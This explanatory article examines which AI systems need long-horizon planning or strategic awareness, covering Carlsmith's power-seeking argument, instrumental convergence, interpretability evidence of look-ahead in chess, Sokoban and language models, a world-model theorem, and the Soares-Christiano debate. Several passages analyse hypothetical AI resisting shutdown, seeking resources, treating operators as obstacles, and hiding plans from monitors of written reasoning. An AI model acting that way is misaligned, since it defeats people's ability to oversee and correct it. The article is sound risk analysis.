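# Which AI systems need long-horizon planning or strategic awareness

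## Agentic planning, strategic awareness and the question they raise

Only some artificial intelligence (AI) systems plan. A spam filter just labels messages, but a coding agent, which is a language model with access to a computer, can take a goal in plain words, work out steps toward it, carry them out and change course when a step fails. People who fear that AI could one day take power from humanity mostly worry about systems that plan, especially those that also understand how control over money, computers and people would help a plan succeed. It is far from obvious that useful work requires such systems. If AI can do most of that work without planning toward goals or understanding power, an important argument for takeover risk applies much less widely, because few people would have a reason to build the systems it describes.

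In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the two abilities agentic planning and strategic awareness. He expects incentives to favour systems that have both, but adds that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

### Why planners might seek power

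Philosophers link planning to power through instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a planner the same reasons to gain resources and to keep anyone from stopping it. One system may aim to produce paperclips and another to cure a disease, but more money and computing power would help both, and neither can finish once someone has switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates for such shared sub-goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, information and better cognitive abilities.

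Philosophers dispute how much follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power could help with many goals even if few agents pursued it, and that agents could pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish the catastrophic version. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim, but shows that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals often cannot rank its options by power. The claim is therefore less useful for predicting behaviour than it seems, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

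The dispute concerns agents that choose actions for their effects. A thermostat would heat a house faster with a bigger boiler, but it has no means of acting on that fact. It can be harder to tell whether a trained system is such an agent. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The players learned to take control of blocks and ramps, though they got no reward for touching these objects. Carlsmith cites the result as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources, but notes that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to the players.

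### The three definitions

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties together. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. It does not need to match people at everything. A collection of smaller programs can also qualify if together they come close to fully automating the tasks.

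Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A world model is information, in any form, that can be used to predict what state follows from a given state and action. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller knows roughly what booking a flight or oversleeping will lead to, and picks actions whose results suit the purpose. Pulling a hand off a hot stove looks more like a reflex than a plan. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm. A system counts as planning if it works enough like the traveller for an observer to predict its behaviour in the same way. He concedes that the line between planning and reflex is blurry, since all complex thought consists of many simple steps, and he considers confusion about these concepts one of the most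 likely reasons that arguments like his would mislead.

The definition is broader than the word "agent" may suggest. A planner need not contain an explicit utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) or behave as if it were maximising one. It also need not have open-ended goals. It may plan only when given a task and have no objective between tasks. Many interacting parts can together make up a planner, even if none of them plans on its own. A system with few ways to act on the world, such as one that only answers questions, can still qualify. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a system meets the definition.

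Because agentic planning is a broad category, arguments that only some kinds of agent lack usefulness are limited reassurance. Carlsmith observes that many of the best-known arguments against the usefulness of AI agents, made by the technologist K. Eric Drexler, concern agents that improve themselves or pursue goals without bounds. Someone could accept all of those arguments and still expect businesses to want a system that plans for an afternoon and then stops, which would also be an agentic planner.

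A planner has strategic awareness if its world model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As rough tests, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. This ability comes in degrees. The planning also has to draw on it, so a system that holds a lot of political and military history but never uses it to choose what to do is not strategically aware in this sense.

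### Four cases

A thermostat repeatedly returns a room to a set temperature, but it does not plan, because it uses nothing like a model of what its switching will cause. Carlsmith excludes forest fires and balls rolling downhill for the same reason. Definitions based only on behaviour have more trouble excluding thermostats. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that keeps steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles, and a thermostat arguably does a little of that. Carlsmith stresses planning partly because people readily say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house warm, but are less tempted to say it is planning to.

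AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google DeepMind, plans by using a model of the game to look ahead and choose moves. Its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith puts self-driving cars in the same group, though he cautions that he had not studied them closely. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route planning over a limited model of the world with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. Such a system can plan a drive, but it cannot work out what would follow if the car resisted its owner.

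In the fourth case, Carlsmith imagines a language model like GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, continuing a prompt that introduces an excellent business plan. The model may write a good plan, but this does not make it an agentic planner under his definition.

### Writing a plan and acting on one

An agentic planner chooses its outputs for the effects it predicts they will have. A pure text predictor can also write a plan, but it chooses words because they are likely to follow the words before them. It doesn't have to consider what will happen once somebody reads the plan, or prefer one result to another. Even if it wrote a plan to buy up every competitor and lobby the government, it would still not be seeking power.

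However, a system's output alone cannot show whether it plans. Carlsmith allows that a system like GPT-3 might do something like agentic planning internally while it composes text, and that readers might not be able to tell. In a 2025 essay, he explicitly distinguished the capability to plan from behaviour that a planning process drives. A language model might be able to plan but produce its output in some other way. He added two conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him. The system has to stick to its plan long enough to execute it, and the plans it considers have to include at least one that involves seizing power. A system that understands power well can still fail to meet the second condition.

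A small change in how a model is used can turn it from a writer of plans into an agent. In the "language agents" that Tarsney describes, a person supplies an objective, the model develops a plan, and other software carries out the plan automatically and updates it with feedback from the environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes AI built without agency, but concedes that a user could turn such a system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Classification therefore has to cover the model together with the people and software that act on its plans. If a manager reads a model's proposals and throws most of them away, the model is only a plan-writer, but it can become the core of an agentic planner at a company that lets software execute whatever it proposes.

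### Names for kinds of system

Writers use several labels for systems with more or less of these abilities. A tool carries out a specific instruction, such as sending an email, and keeps no objective between interactions. An oracle answers questions. An AI service, in Drexler's term, delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A predictor outputs probabilities or estimates and is not designed to choose outputs for their effects. An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A general optimiser searches across many domains for the actions that best serve an objective.

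The predictor differs from the last two in what it searches for. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes prediction as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through policies, which are rules for choosing actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes a system whose design depends on this difference. The system would forecast what agents will do, including how they will plan and deceive, without choosing its forecasts to cause any particular outcome.

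In practice the labels overlap. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", so it used a combination of properties that systems have to varying degrees: reaching a goal without precise instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, and acting as if in pursuit of an objective. A system labelled an oracle can also plan. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes question-answering systems that break a goal into parts, generate their own intermediate queries, evaluate partial results, revise their plan and decide when to stop, without access to an outside environment. The person asking the question sees only the reply, so finding out whether an oracle plans requires knowing how it arrives at its answers.

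### What it means to need an ability

The claim that useful AI "needs" planning or strategic awareness can mean that a task cannot be done without the ability, that building a system with the ability is the most efficient way to do the task, or that any system trained enough will develop the ability even if its developers don't aim for it. These three meanings correspond roughly to the three reasons Carlsmith gives for expecting APS systems, and each requires different evidence.

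One system that does a task without an ability is enough to refute the claim that the task strictly requires it. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim, that many valuable tasks require these abilities or benefit substantially from them. He has in mind work such as selling a new product, running a scientific experiment or winning a political campaign, where the situation is complex and new and leaves little room for trial and error. Counterexamples are weaker evidence against this claim, because a company may manage without a planner and still do noticeably worse than a rival that has one.

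The cheapest way to build an AI system depends on current techniques. In Carlsmith's analogy, if people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, there may be too little data to train a separate system for each of most useful tasks, so developers might find it cheapest to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each job. A new training method could make separate systems cheaper, even if the tasks stayed the same.

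Abilities that designers did not ask for are the hardest to rule out by thinking about the task, so evidence about them has to come from examining trained systems. Enough training on text prediction might produce internal planning that the designers neither intended nor noticed. A system might also infer strategically important facts from material that looked harmless to the people who selected it. Whether such abilities appear still depends partly on how useful they are. Carlsmith reasons that the more planning helps with a task, the more likely strong optimisation is to produce it, and of his three reasons he puts the most weight on usefulness.

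Carlsmith is also wary of his intuition that machines must plan with a broad understanding of their situation because people doing the same work do. He judges the record of such inferences to be quite poor. Driving, for example, seems to require a general grasp of what is going on, yet the self-driving cars he considered had little of it. In the 2025 essay, he expects that a large amount of useful cognitive work is possible without dangerous agents. But he also holds that agents meeting most of his conditions are the default path, and that existing agents already meet many of them.

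Those two views are compatible because a system can have capabilities that its task does not require. Translation does not seem to require strategic awareness, but the system doing it may be a language model. Developers commonly train these models on huge collections of internet text, which Carlsmith considers a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Such a model may know about politics, computer security and its own developers even if translation requires none of this, so the simplicity of the task is no evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. The takeover argument applies to the system that a company deploys, so showing that translation needs no planning lowers the risk only if the company also chooses a translation system that does not plan.

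## Systems that perform planning tasks without an explicit search

Chess is a standard example of a task that takes planning, and for decades the planning was visible in the programs' code. A program tried out moves in a model of the game and chose the one that led to the best position it could find. Some newer neural networks play at grandmaster level without this procedure. They may still plan, since researchers have found signs of planning inside similar networks.

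### Chess with and without search

The traditional procedure is tree search. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, produces about 800,000 sequences.

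Strong chess programs search selectively. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, combines search with a small neural network that scores positions quickly. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, and the open-source Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search. Their neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate who will win, and the programs devote more of their search to the moves that keep looking good.

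In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It plays by scoring every legal move and picking the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

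In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorized positions cannot explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while bots play on, that bots may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups might not be comparable. The network also has trouble finishing games. It sees only the current board, and when several moves all score close to 100%, it may start on one winning line and switch to another a turn later. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish, a search program, choose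 the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

They also ran a tournament among several programs, some with their search switched off:

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
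| Leela, move-suggesting network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Strong chess does not require search during play, but search helps, and Leela gained more than 500 rating points from it. Better network design can make up part of the difference. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the 270-million-parameter network with a thirtieth of the computation. Their network processes the position once and plays the move it ranks highest, instead of scoring each legal move separately.

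But all of these networks learned from search. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million games that an older network had played with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's developers train its move suggestions to match how often a search visited each move. Much of the looking ahead took place before the game began, and the networks learned to approximate its results. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained to predict text, had no such specialised training and reached a rating of only 1755 against bots.

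### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could approximate search results either by learning a huge number of rules of thumb about what good positions look like or by learning to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela's move-suggesting network, with the outer search switched off. This network chooses a move in a single forward pass, which is one run through its 15 layers. It keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for the square where a piece will land later already hold information about that move.

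The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not, because rules of thumb are less likely to be enough for these. Leela makes the first and third moves in each puzzle, and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and recorded Leela's activations. They then copied these activations, one square at a time, into a run on the original board. If copying a square's activations spoils Leela's answer, the answer depended on information stored at that square.

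The third move's landing square had an unusually large influence on Leela's choice of first move. Overwriting the activations for that square in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found that one of the about 1.5 million connections Leela computes for each position often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%, or lower, in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of activations, which predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

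Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they could not describe the algorithm it uses. They studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternative lines, as a tree search does.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which Leela favoured two good first moves about equally. Overwriting the network's activations for squares in one line often pushed it towards the other, which suggests that it evaluates both lines. On longer puzzles, Cruz found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and some components mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

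Later work has not settled this. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into simpler parts and found verifiable tactical considerations and signs of parallel reasoning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned priors, roughly the network's expectations about which moves are good, override its look-ahead. If so, finding look-ahead inside a network does not show that the look-ahead decides the move.

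### A plan inside a puzzle-solving agent

Leela learned from the results of a search, so any look-ahead inside it might be an imitation of that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test with an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. "Model-free" means that the agent's designers gave it no world model and no procedure for trying out moves in one. Its network does carry a memory from step to step, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

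Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They first trained probes to read from the agent's memory the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some puzzles the agent appeared to drop a route that would not work and build a longer one.

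The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's memory to represent a plan to take the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Edits meant to make it push a box the long way worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps before its first move also made its internal plans more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to search.

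*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this general kind. Parts of the network's memory store future pushes, and the learned weights between them encode how each action changes a position, which is a piece of a world model. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. The network learned all of this in training. The finding fits with a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models, though Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

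### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but at least one appears to plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended on "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The researchers could also insert "green", which neither rhymed nor fitted.

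Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence rests on a few examples from one closed model. Three groups tested open models in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines hidden planning as having an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In one test, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" correctly, it must already represent "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this kind of task consistently. Suppressing the "accountant" activations made the correct "an" less likely.

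In couplets, the same models met only the first condition. When the researchers altered the activations at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to a new rhyme, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better. Hanna and Ameisen found that this was because the model starts the second line with little planning and, near the end, uses the first line to determine the rhyme.

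Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called hidden planning universal. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the final word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word came from the right rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words must have been leading towards the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that a probe can read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models, but that only one model tested, Gemma-3-27B, uses that information there. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, keep drawing on the rhyme word in the first line.

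These results conflict less than they seem to. Ma and Rui's negative finding is about where the information is stored, and a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing it at the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that in the model whose mechanism they traced most closely, rhyme information mainly affects words near the end of the line. There is evidence that many models prepare a few words ahead, but there is evidence of whole-line planning in only a few. Maar and colleagues found that planning increases with model size, as did Hanna and Ameisen. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary text training may discourage planning, because the model always sees the correct previous word even if it would have chosen badly. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its earlier choices.

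### Judging a task by how people do it

Carlsmith used driving as an example of why he distrusts conclusions about AI drawn from how people do a task, and the same caution applies to chess. Human players work through sequences of moves, and programmers long built engines that did the same, but a network can reach grandmaster level without tree search during play.

Strong chess may still require planning. Jenner and colleagues note that the network of Ruoss and colleagues resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Its weights may therefore do part of the job of a search procedure, even though its code contains none. The Sokoban agent shows that a system can learn to do this even without a search to imitate. A developer who wants a predictor without goals therefore cannot ensure that result just by leaving the planner out of the design.

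Some of these systems are hard to classify by Carlsmith's standard, which is whether treating a system as a planner predicts its behaviour. He counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, uses long and flexible strategies, but he leaves open whether it is an agentic planner because it is unclear how far it represents the consequences of those strategies. Treating the searchless chess network as a planner predicts its behaviour well in sharp tactical positions but badly in won positions, where a planner would finish the game.

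The same uncertainty affects tasks that seem to need no planning. Carlsmith's examples include classifying proteins and predicting human responses, but he limits his claim about them to current levels of performance. Much stronger training might produce other methods, as it did when larger language models began to prepare for words they had yet to write.

### Plans that last one step and goals that last days

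The plans in these studies are short-lived. Leela's look-ahead lasts for one forward pass, and the version that Jenner and colleagues studied computes each move from the current board alone. This can still be agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, because he allows that a system may plan to choose a single action. But like AlphaGo, the network has no strategic awareness.

To pursue a goal for days, a system needs some way of keeping to it. A system without memory can do this to a degree by working out the same plan again at every step, as long as one plan is clearly the best. When several are equally good, it may switch between them, as the searchless chess network did until researchers used Stockfish to keep it to one. The Sokoban agent does better because its memory carries the plan forward. Researchers changed its route over a whole puzzle by editing that memory, but its objective lasts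 only until the puzzle ends.

A language model can follow a plan for much longer if it writes the plan down. If software saves the text and feeds it back, the model can return to its goal and unfinished steps a week later, even if no single forward pass looks more than a few words ahead. Short plans inside the network are therefore little evidence about how long the whole system can pursue a goal. These internal plans matter more for oversight, because people can read a plan in saved text but need special tools to find one in activations. Hanna and Ameisen raise the possibility that a model with strong hidden planning could work towards a secret goal without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. They found little planning that complex in the Qwen-3 models.

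## What long-horizon tasks require of a system

A long-horizon task involves many dependent steps and obstacles that nobody can fully foresee. Such tasks require more than keeping to a plan. Some researchers argue that any system that does well at them must have certain properties, however its developers built it. Researchers have proved that agents able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model. A more contested claim is that a system that succeeds at long tasks will also behave as though it wants something.

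### A theorem about agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have an internal model of the world to be good at enough different multi-step goals. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it.

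Their theorem concerns an agent in a simple artificial world with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another is fixed, and a world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that returns the next action given a goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the rule works inside or how the agent learned it.

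The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger has three sub-goals, so its goal depth, n, is 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer, in which case its depth is that of the longest alternative.

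The theorem allows the agent to make mistakes. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Now take any action that leads from one state to another with probability p. Richens and colleagues proved that someone who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of p with an error of at most

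√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent's choices must therefore already contain the information. For an outcome that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.07 |

The error limit at depth 2 is useless, since any guess at a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. At depth 101, the estimate must fall between about 0.43 and 0.57. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but if it can do that at depth 1,001, the probability can be estimated just as precisely from its choices. So an agent can be quite unreliable at very long tasks and still need an accurate model.

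Under the theorem, an agent needs to know less about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent could do well at long tasks and still have little idea how likely an unusual accident is.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to learn this probability by watching the agent. The agent's goal lets it turn either left or right and then press the button ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the light comes on at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the light comes on more than r times. Its first move therefore shows which bet it has taken.

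If r is 2, turning right is the better bet, because the light has a 62% chance of coming on more than twice. If r is 3, turning left is better, because the light has a 65% chance of coming on at most three times. A good agent will therefore switch from right to left when an observer raises r from 2 to 3. The median number of lights in ten presses must then be three, so p must be near 0.3. More presses give a more precise estimate and also make the goal deeper.

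An agent's mistakes make its switching point less precise, but the point can still be detected. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, which is not the case at either value of r here. A much less reliable agent might choose wrongly over ten presses. Over 1,000 presses, though, the light is so unlikely to come on more than 400 times that almost no agent with any success at such goals could bet on it, so greater depth makes up for a high failure rate.

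Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold without its strictest assumption, though the test world was tiny.

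The result depends on goals that take more than one step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues considered myopic agents, which only have to reach a goal state with their next action. They proved that an observer cannot narrow down any of the world's probabilities by watching such an agent, even if the agent is optimal, because it only needs to pick the action most likely to work. For example, it would press the first of two buttons whether their success rates were 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%.

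"Myopic" here describes an agent's goals, not its memory. Leela is not myopic in this sense, even without a memory of earlier moves, because it favours moves that lead to a win much later.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the first theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that chooses its bets by tossing a coin will do at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though nothing can be learned from its choices. The estimates are also less precise. When p is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error at depth 201 can be about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not choose at random. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that do not choose at random, goals with two alternatives are enough to recover a world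 model, whereas the original proof used goals with a great many.

The extension also covers agents that see only part of the world, but this is weaker evidence about real agents than it may seem, because the result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can wander at random until it reaches the right states, without knowing that it has succeeded, and only its first choice requires any knowledge. Cifuentes concedes that this is counterintuitive and that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

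### Which long tasks the theorems cover

Goal depth does not measure time. A program that carries out a thousand ordered steps in a second has a goal of depth 1,000, while one that waits ten years for a single event has a goal of depth 1. Winning a chess game also has depth 1, however many moves it takes, because the goal is only to reach one of a set of final positions. Neither theorem establishes what such goals require, because the first gives no useful limit at depth 1 and the second applies only to agents that must succeed at the next step. Evidence that chess networks look ahead therefore has to come from examining the networks, as Jenner and colleagues did.

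The agent must also be able to handle many different goals. A factory robot that makes the same thousand welds on every car performs a long sequence, but it can work from a stored list and could not take on a new thousand-step job, so the theorem does not apply to it. A company that needs one long procedure repeated may therefore be able to do without a world model. If the company wants an assistant that can take on whatever multi-step job comes up, the theorem suggests that the assistant will have a world model whether or not the company sets out to build one.

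Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that the information in a world model exists in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense requires the agent to plan with its world model.

The question of power depends mostly on which world the model describes. The theorem covers only the states and actions in the agent's own environment. An agent could pursue goals of great depth in a simulated warehouse without knowing that it has an owner or an off switch, or that money can buy more forklifts. Skill at long tasks in a closed domain therefore does not bring strategic awareness, although goals that involve other people may require a model of what those people will do.

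The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake and nobody can switch it off for good. The usual argument that planners will resist shutdown depends on shutdown being hard to reverse, so the theorem neither supports nor weakens that argument.

Real environments are much messier. Richens and colleagues argue that when nobody can learn in advance how a domain works, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and must learn as it goes. The informal argument about wanting starts from tasks like these.

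### Why long tasks might require wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses tasks such as large, novel engineering projects. To succeed at them, a system has to achieve a specific, hard-to-reach outcome in the real world, even as surprises keep disrupting its plans.

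Nobody can plan a long-horizon task completely in advance. In biological research, an example Soares has used, a complete plan would have to include a response to every possible result of every experiment, and there would soon be too many branches to manage. Some results would also force the researchers to rethink the whole problem. It is far easier to use a reasoner that responds to results as they come in.

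A successful system therefore has to deal with obstacles as they arise and then return to the same target, because a system that switched targets after each setback would rarely reach its original one. Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of whether it has feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

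Given that definition, being good at long tasks is nearly the same as wanting things, and Soares calls the point almost tautological. The danger comes from his further claim that the target a system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue, and he admits to giving even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want good food, warmth and friends, and they invented birth control. An AI might likewise end up with targets that were only correlated with its training goal. If it had also become very good at removing obstacles, it could treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

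Chess engines show that meeting the definition alone implies little about danger. Soares accepts that an engine wants checkmate to some degree, since it gets there whatever its opponent plays. A commenter on the post objected that the engine would do nothing to stop someone from walking off with the board. Like AlphaGo, it models only the game. An AI could treat its operators as an obstacle only if it had some knowledge of how they might affect its plans, which many long tasks do not require.

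### Systems that pursue whatever goal they receive

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that Soares had overstated the connection. He asked readers to imagine a system that is good at working out which action would do most to bring about some outcome X. It adapts its advice when obstacles appear, so someone could complete a long task by consulting it repeatedly. But if the user asks about a different outcome, Y, the system may work just as hard on that. Its skill at predicting consequences carries over from one request to the next, while the user supplies the target.

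Christiano granted that such a system fits Soares's definition of wanting. But arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and this system's users can change what it wants by changing the request. In his view, the argument seems alarming only because it switches between two meanings of "want".

Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different settings during training is likely to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably comes with it. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and was not specific to long tasks.

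Soares's defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its user requests still wants something. They considered it a separate question whether people can see and control what the system wants, and agreed that the outlook would be fairly good if people could. But they worried that this control would not last, since a more capable system might learn to disguise its reasoning.

Soares had earlier given another reason to doubt that consulting a system is much safer than letting it act. A chess oracle can't list all its moves before the game begins, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies. The user has to consult it again after every move. A user who plays whatever it recommends without understanding why is in effect letting the system play. Supporters of Christiano replied that repeated questions need not give the system a long-term goal of its own, particularly if developers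 train it on people's approval of single steps rather than on distant results.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to look for wanting in the model or in the whole system. A language model with no lasting target can be part of a system that wants something, in Soares's sense, if software repeats the same request until the job is done. As with plans, people can read and rewrite a target much more easily when it is in written instructions than when it is inside the model. One of Christiano's supporters conceded that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, rather than from imitating people or from the structure engineers had built around the model.

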